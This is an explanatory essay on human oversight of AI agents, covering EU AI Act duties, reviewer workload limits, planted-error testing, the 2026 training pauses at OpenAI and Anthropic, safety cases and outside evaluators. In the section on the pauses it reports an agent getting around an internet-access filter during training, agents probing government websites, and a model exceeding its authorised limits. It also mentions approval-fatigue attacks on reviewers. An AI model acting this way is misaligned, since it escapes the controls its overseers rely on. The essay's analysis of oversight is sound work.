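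All sides reject a reviewer who approves everything without reading it, but they disagree about what to do when the reviewer can't do the job. Suppose a benefits office uses an algorithm for 1,000 decisions a month, 50 of them wrong, and a caseworker with four minutes per decision corrects ten of those. Anthropic's argument would support replacing the routine approvals with monitoring that catches more errors. Someone who wants the caseworker to have real authority might allow 20 minutes per decision and full access to the files, which would raise review time from 67 hours a month to 333. Green would question whether the office should use the algorithm at all, and would have required the office to justify using it before the first decision.

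Anthropic and Green disagree partly because they have different cases in mind. Anthropic was writing about agents, many of them coding agents whose users chose them and can often undo their mistakes. Green was writing about people who are subject to a government decision and never chose the algorithm. They also disagree about the burden of proof. Anthropic would let agents run while methods for measuring oversight improve, whereas Green would keep a government from using an algorithm until it has the evidence.

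### The legal duty in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in recruitment, credit decisions, education and law enforcement, and in products such as medical devices and lifts. Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that they aren't necessarily high-risk. These rules wouldn't normally require a developer who is building an ordinary website with a coding agent to review the agent's commands.

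Article 14 mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
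- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets separate duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

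Neither article limits how many decisions one person may oversee or sets the share of errors they must catch. A bank could assign one well-trained employee to 400 loan decisions a day. A regulator might argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but this isn't explicit in the text. Article 14 comes closest to setting a staffing level in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

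Gardhouse and colleagues find a larger gap, arguing that providers must specify oversight measures but nothing clearly requires deployers to carry them out. This reading is debatable, because Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider." That wording seems to imply that deployers will implement the measures, and a court may have to settle the question.

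Their other objection, which is specific to agents, is that there may be no "safe state" to stop in, for example when an agent has sent half of a batch of payments.

The Act may nevertheless stop companies from relying on a nominal reviewer to avoid its rules for high-risk systems, which would partly answer Green's worry. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that, under draft European Commission guidance, whether a system is high-risk depends on how much it actually influences a decision. A system may therefore still be high-risk when a person formally makes the final choice. For example, an employer couldn't count on avoiding the rules by having a manager approve an AI system's ranking of job applicants.

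None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly beforehand. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (3 December 2026) gives the same dates.

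Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that lawmakers delayed the duties because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up their authorities. The new dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts selling a recruitment system in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 14 for as long as it leaves the design largely alone. (Separate rules apply to systems for public authorities.)

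### Letting agents earn more freedom

The Singapore Consensus has no legal force, but more than 100 people contributed to it, including some from leading AI companies, government institutes and universities in 13 countries. Its companion report on agents lists human oversight as the last of ten principles. Bengio and colleagues accept that people can't approve every action in a long chain. They recommend that people make the decisions at defined points, which depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review its actions in batches or use AI to help them.

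Singapore's guidance on agents, which the report cites, lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Some products already work similarly. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

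Under the principle, a company can relax its approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This makes sense only if the company also knows what share of harmful actions its reviewers catch. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful. Alert reviewers who catch 60% of the harmful actions will record 60, while tired ones who catch 14% will record 14. The same agent appears to take about a quarter as many harmful actions when its reviewers are tired. A company that relied on this record would give the agent more freedom while its reviewers were missing most of the harmful actions.

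Competitive pressure also gives a company a reason to decide that its agent can be trusted with more freedom. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves. The certifier would need its own reviewers, but customers would no longer have to rely on the developer's judgement.

### Matching agents' work to reviewers' time

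Reid and colleagues' framework for multi-agent systems, published in August 2026, treats reviewer time as something an organisation should budget. Each reviewer gets a maximum load for each level of risk over a given period. If the agents exceed that limit, the system must slow them down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers.

Suppose a reviewer can handle 60 high-risk requests in an eight-hour day, at eight minutes each, and the agents send 90. Without a limit on requests, either the backlog grows by 30 a day or the reviewer spends just over five minutes on each and probably misses more. If software limits the agents to 60 requests a day, it slows them by a third. The company can easily measure the output it loses but might never have known about the mistakes it avoids, so its managers will be tempted to raise the limit or reclassify some actions as low-risk.

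To spot overload early, Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long requests wait, how many a reviewer approves per hour, how long they spend on each and how often they refuse or pass one on. They also recommend planting known errors among the requests to see whether reviewers catch them. An organisation could let managers raise the limit only while reviewers catch enough of these errors, which would make it harder to gain speed by lowering accuracy.

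The planted errors can be invented or come from past work. For past work, someone first establishes the right answer with plenty of time, and the organisation then checks whether reviewers reach it under their normal load. If unhurried reviewers catch 45 of 50 bad actions and busy ones catch 20, the workload accounts for roughly 25 of the misses.

Small tests measure a reviewer's detection rate only roughly. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Testing may also raise the detection rate. If the real work contains only eight dangerous actions a month, adding 20 fake ones means reviewers see such actions much more often, and they may become more alert. That would be a good reason to keep planting errors, but the measured rate wouldn't apply to a team that had stopped.

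The framework also recommends sorting requests by risk. Automated rules would handle low-risk, reversible actions, and people would review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar, high-impact, uncertain or directed outside the organisation. Reviewers would also make some ordinary decisions, to stay engaged and maintain their skills.

Organisations have tried some of these ideas more than others. Sorting by risk is common. Operator does it, and so do the companies that still check changes to live systems by hand. But in Yan's experiment, people who saw only the riskier prompts did no better than people who saw every prompt. Planted errors are routine in airport security, and Anthropic used a version of them in its study of paid testers. The nearest working example of a load limit is probably Zoox, which adds staff or takes robotaxis off the road when its remote assistants are too busy. This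 keeps waiting times down but doesn't show that the assistants make better decisions. Reid and colleagues present their load limit for agents as a recommendation, and a good trial would compare detection rates with and without it.

Attackers might also exploit a load limit. Bengio and colleagues cite Google DeepMind researchers who expect attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. If an attacker floods reviewers with harmless requests, automatic slowing protects the reviewers' attention but also lets the attacker bring the company's agents almost to a halt.

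### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed or stopped some of their own development while they worked on safeguards. The pauses affected different kinds of work, and several involved reinforcement learning, which trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding good results.

The table's first row comes from OpenAI's account of its long-running model. The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and the information about Anthropic's pause comes from its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The last row comes from Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

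| Company and date | What stopped | How or when it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before 20 July | Internal access to a long-running model | Limited access resumed with a new monitor and other safeguards |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | After two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The run restarted on 28 August |
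| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside cyber evaluations, and reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments | The pause on higher-risk training was to last several weeks |
| OpenAI, announced by 25 September | All other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools | OpenAI said it would resume training once confident in additional safeguards |

The September pause had the widest scope. Press Trust of India reported that the pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within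 its authorised limits in internal tests.

These cases are evidence that companies will sometimes give up speed for safety, even with strong competitors. The August pauses are weaker evidence than the September one because they were short and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. An open-ended pause and a cancelled release were probably bigger sacrifices, but they came after public incidents, when carrying on as before could have been damaging too.

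The pauses only partly fit the add-reviewers test. More people to read alerts might have helped, but OpenAI also needed engineers to build monitors and restrict its agents' network access, so adding reviewers alone would probably not have ended the pauses much sooner. A pause does let people catch up, because the agents stop producing new work while people investigate the old.

The companies decided for themselves when their safeguards were good enough, and under the same commercial pressure as before.

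### Safety cases and outside evaluators

OpenAI has proposed requiring a safety case before a training run can continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough under stated conditions. For a training run, the claims might be that the agents can't reach the internet, that a monitor would detect any attempt, and that someone could stop the run within half an hour. Reviewers would examine the argument and evidence instead of reading millions of actions.

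Such a rule could have helped before the Hugging Face break-in, when staff let the hacking test continue because nobody saw a clear reason to stop. If a safety case had included the claim that the agents couldn't reach the internet, evidence that they had done so would have given staff one. They would then have had to pause the run until someone could defend a new argument, though someone would still have needed to recognize that the evidence contradicted the claim.

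The value of a safety case also depends on the people who check it. If a company's own staff write it under a deadline and their colleagues approve it, it could become another document that people sign without understanding. Comprehension audits would help because they test whether the team can explain the system that the safety case describes.

Outside evaluators could check the argument too. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged that OpenAI would do the same. A matching promise reduces the competitive risk of accepting evaluators, because neither company has to fear that the other will move faster by refusing them.

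Evaluators who work at a company every day could notice a three-day incident that a regulator's occasional inspection would miss, but they would still have far too much to read. Five evaluators who did nothing but read for a 40-hour week would get through about 2.9 million words, or nearly four million tokens. That might cover one or two of the longer transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. The evaluators would have to rely on software to find the important passages, and they would need to be free to choose what it searches. If they can only advise, the company can still continue a run over their objections.
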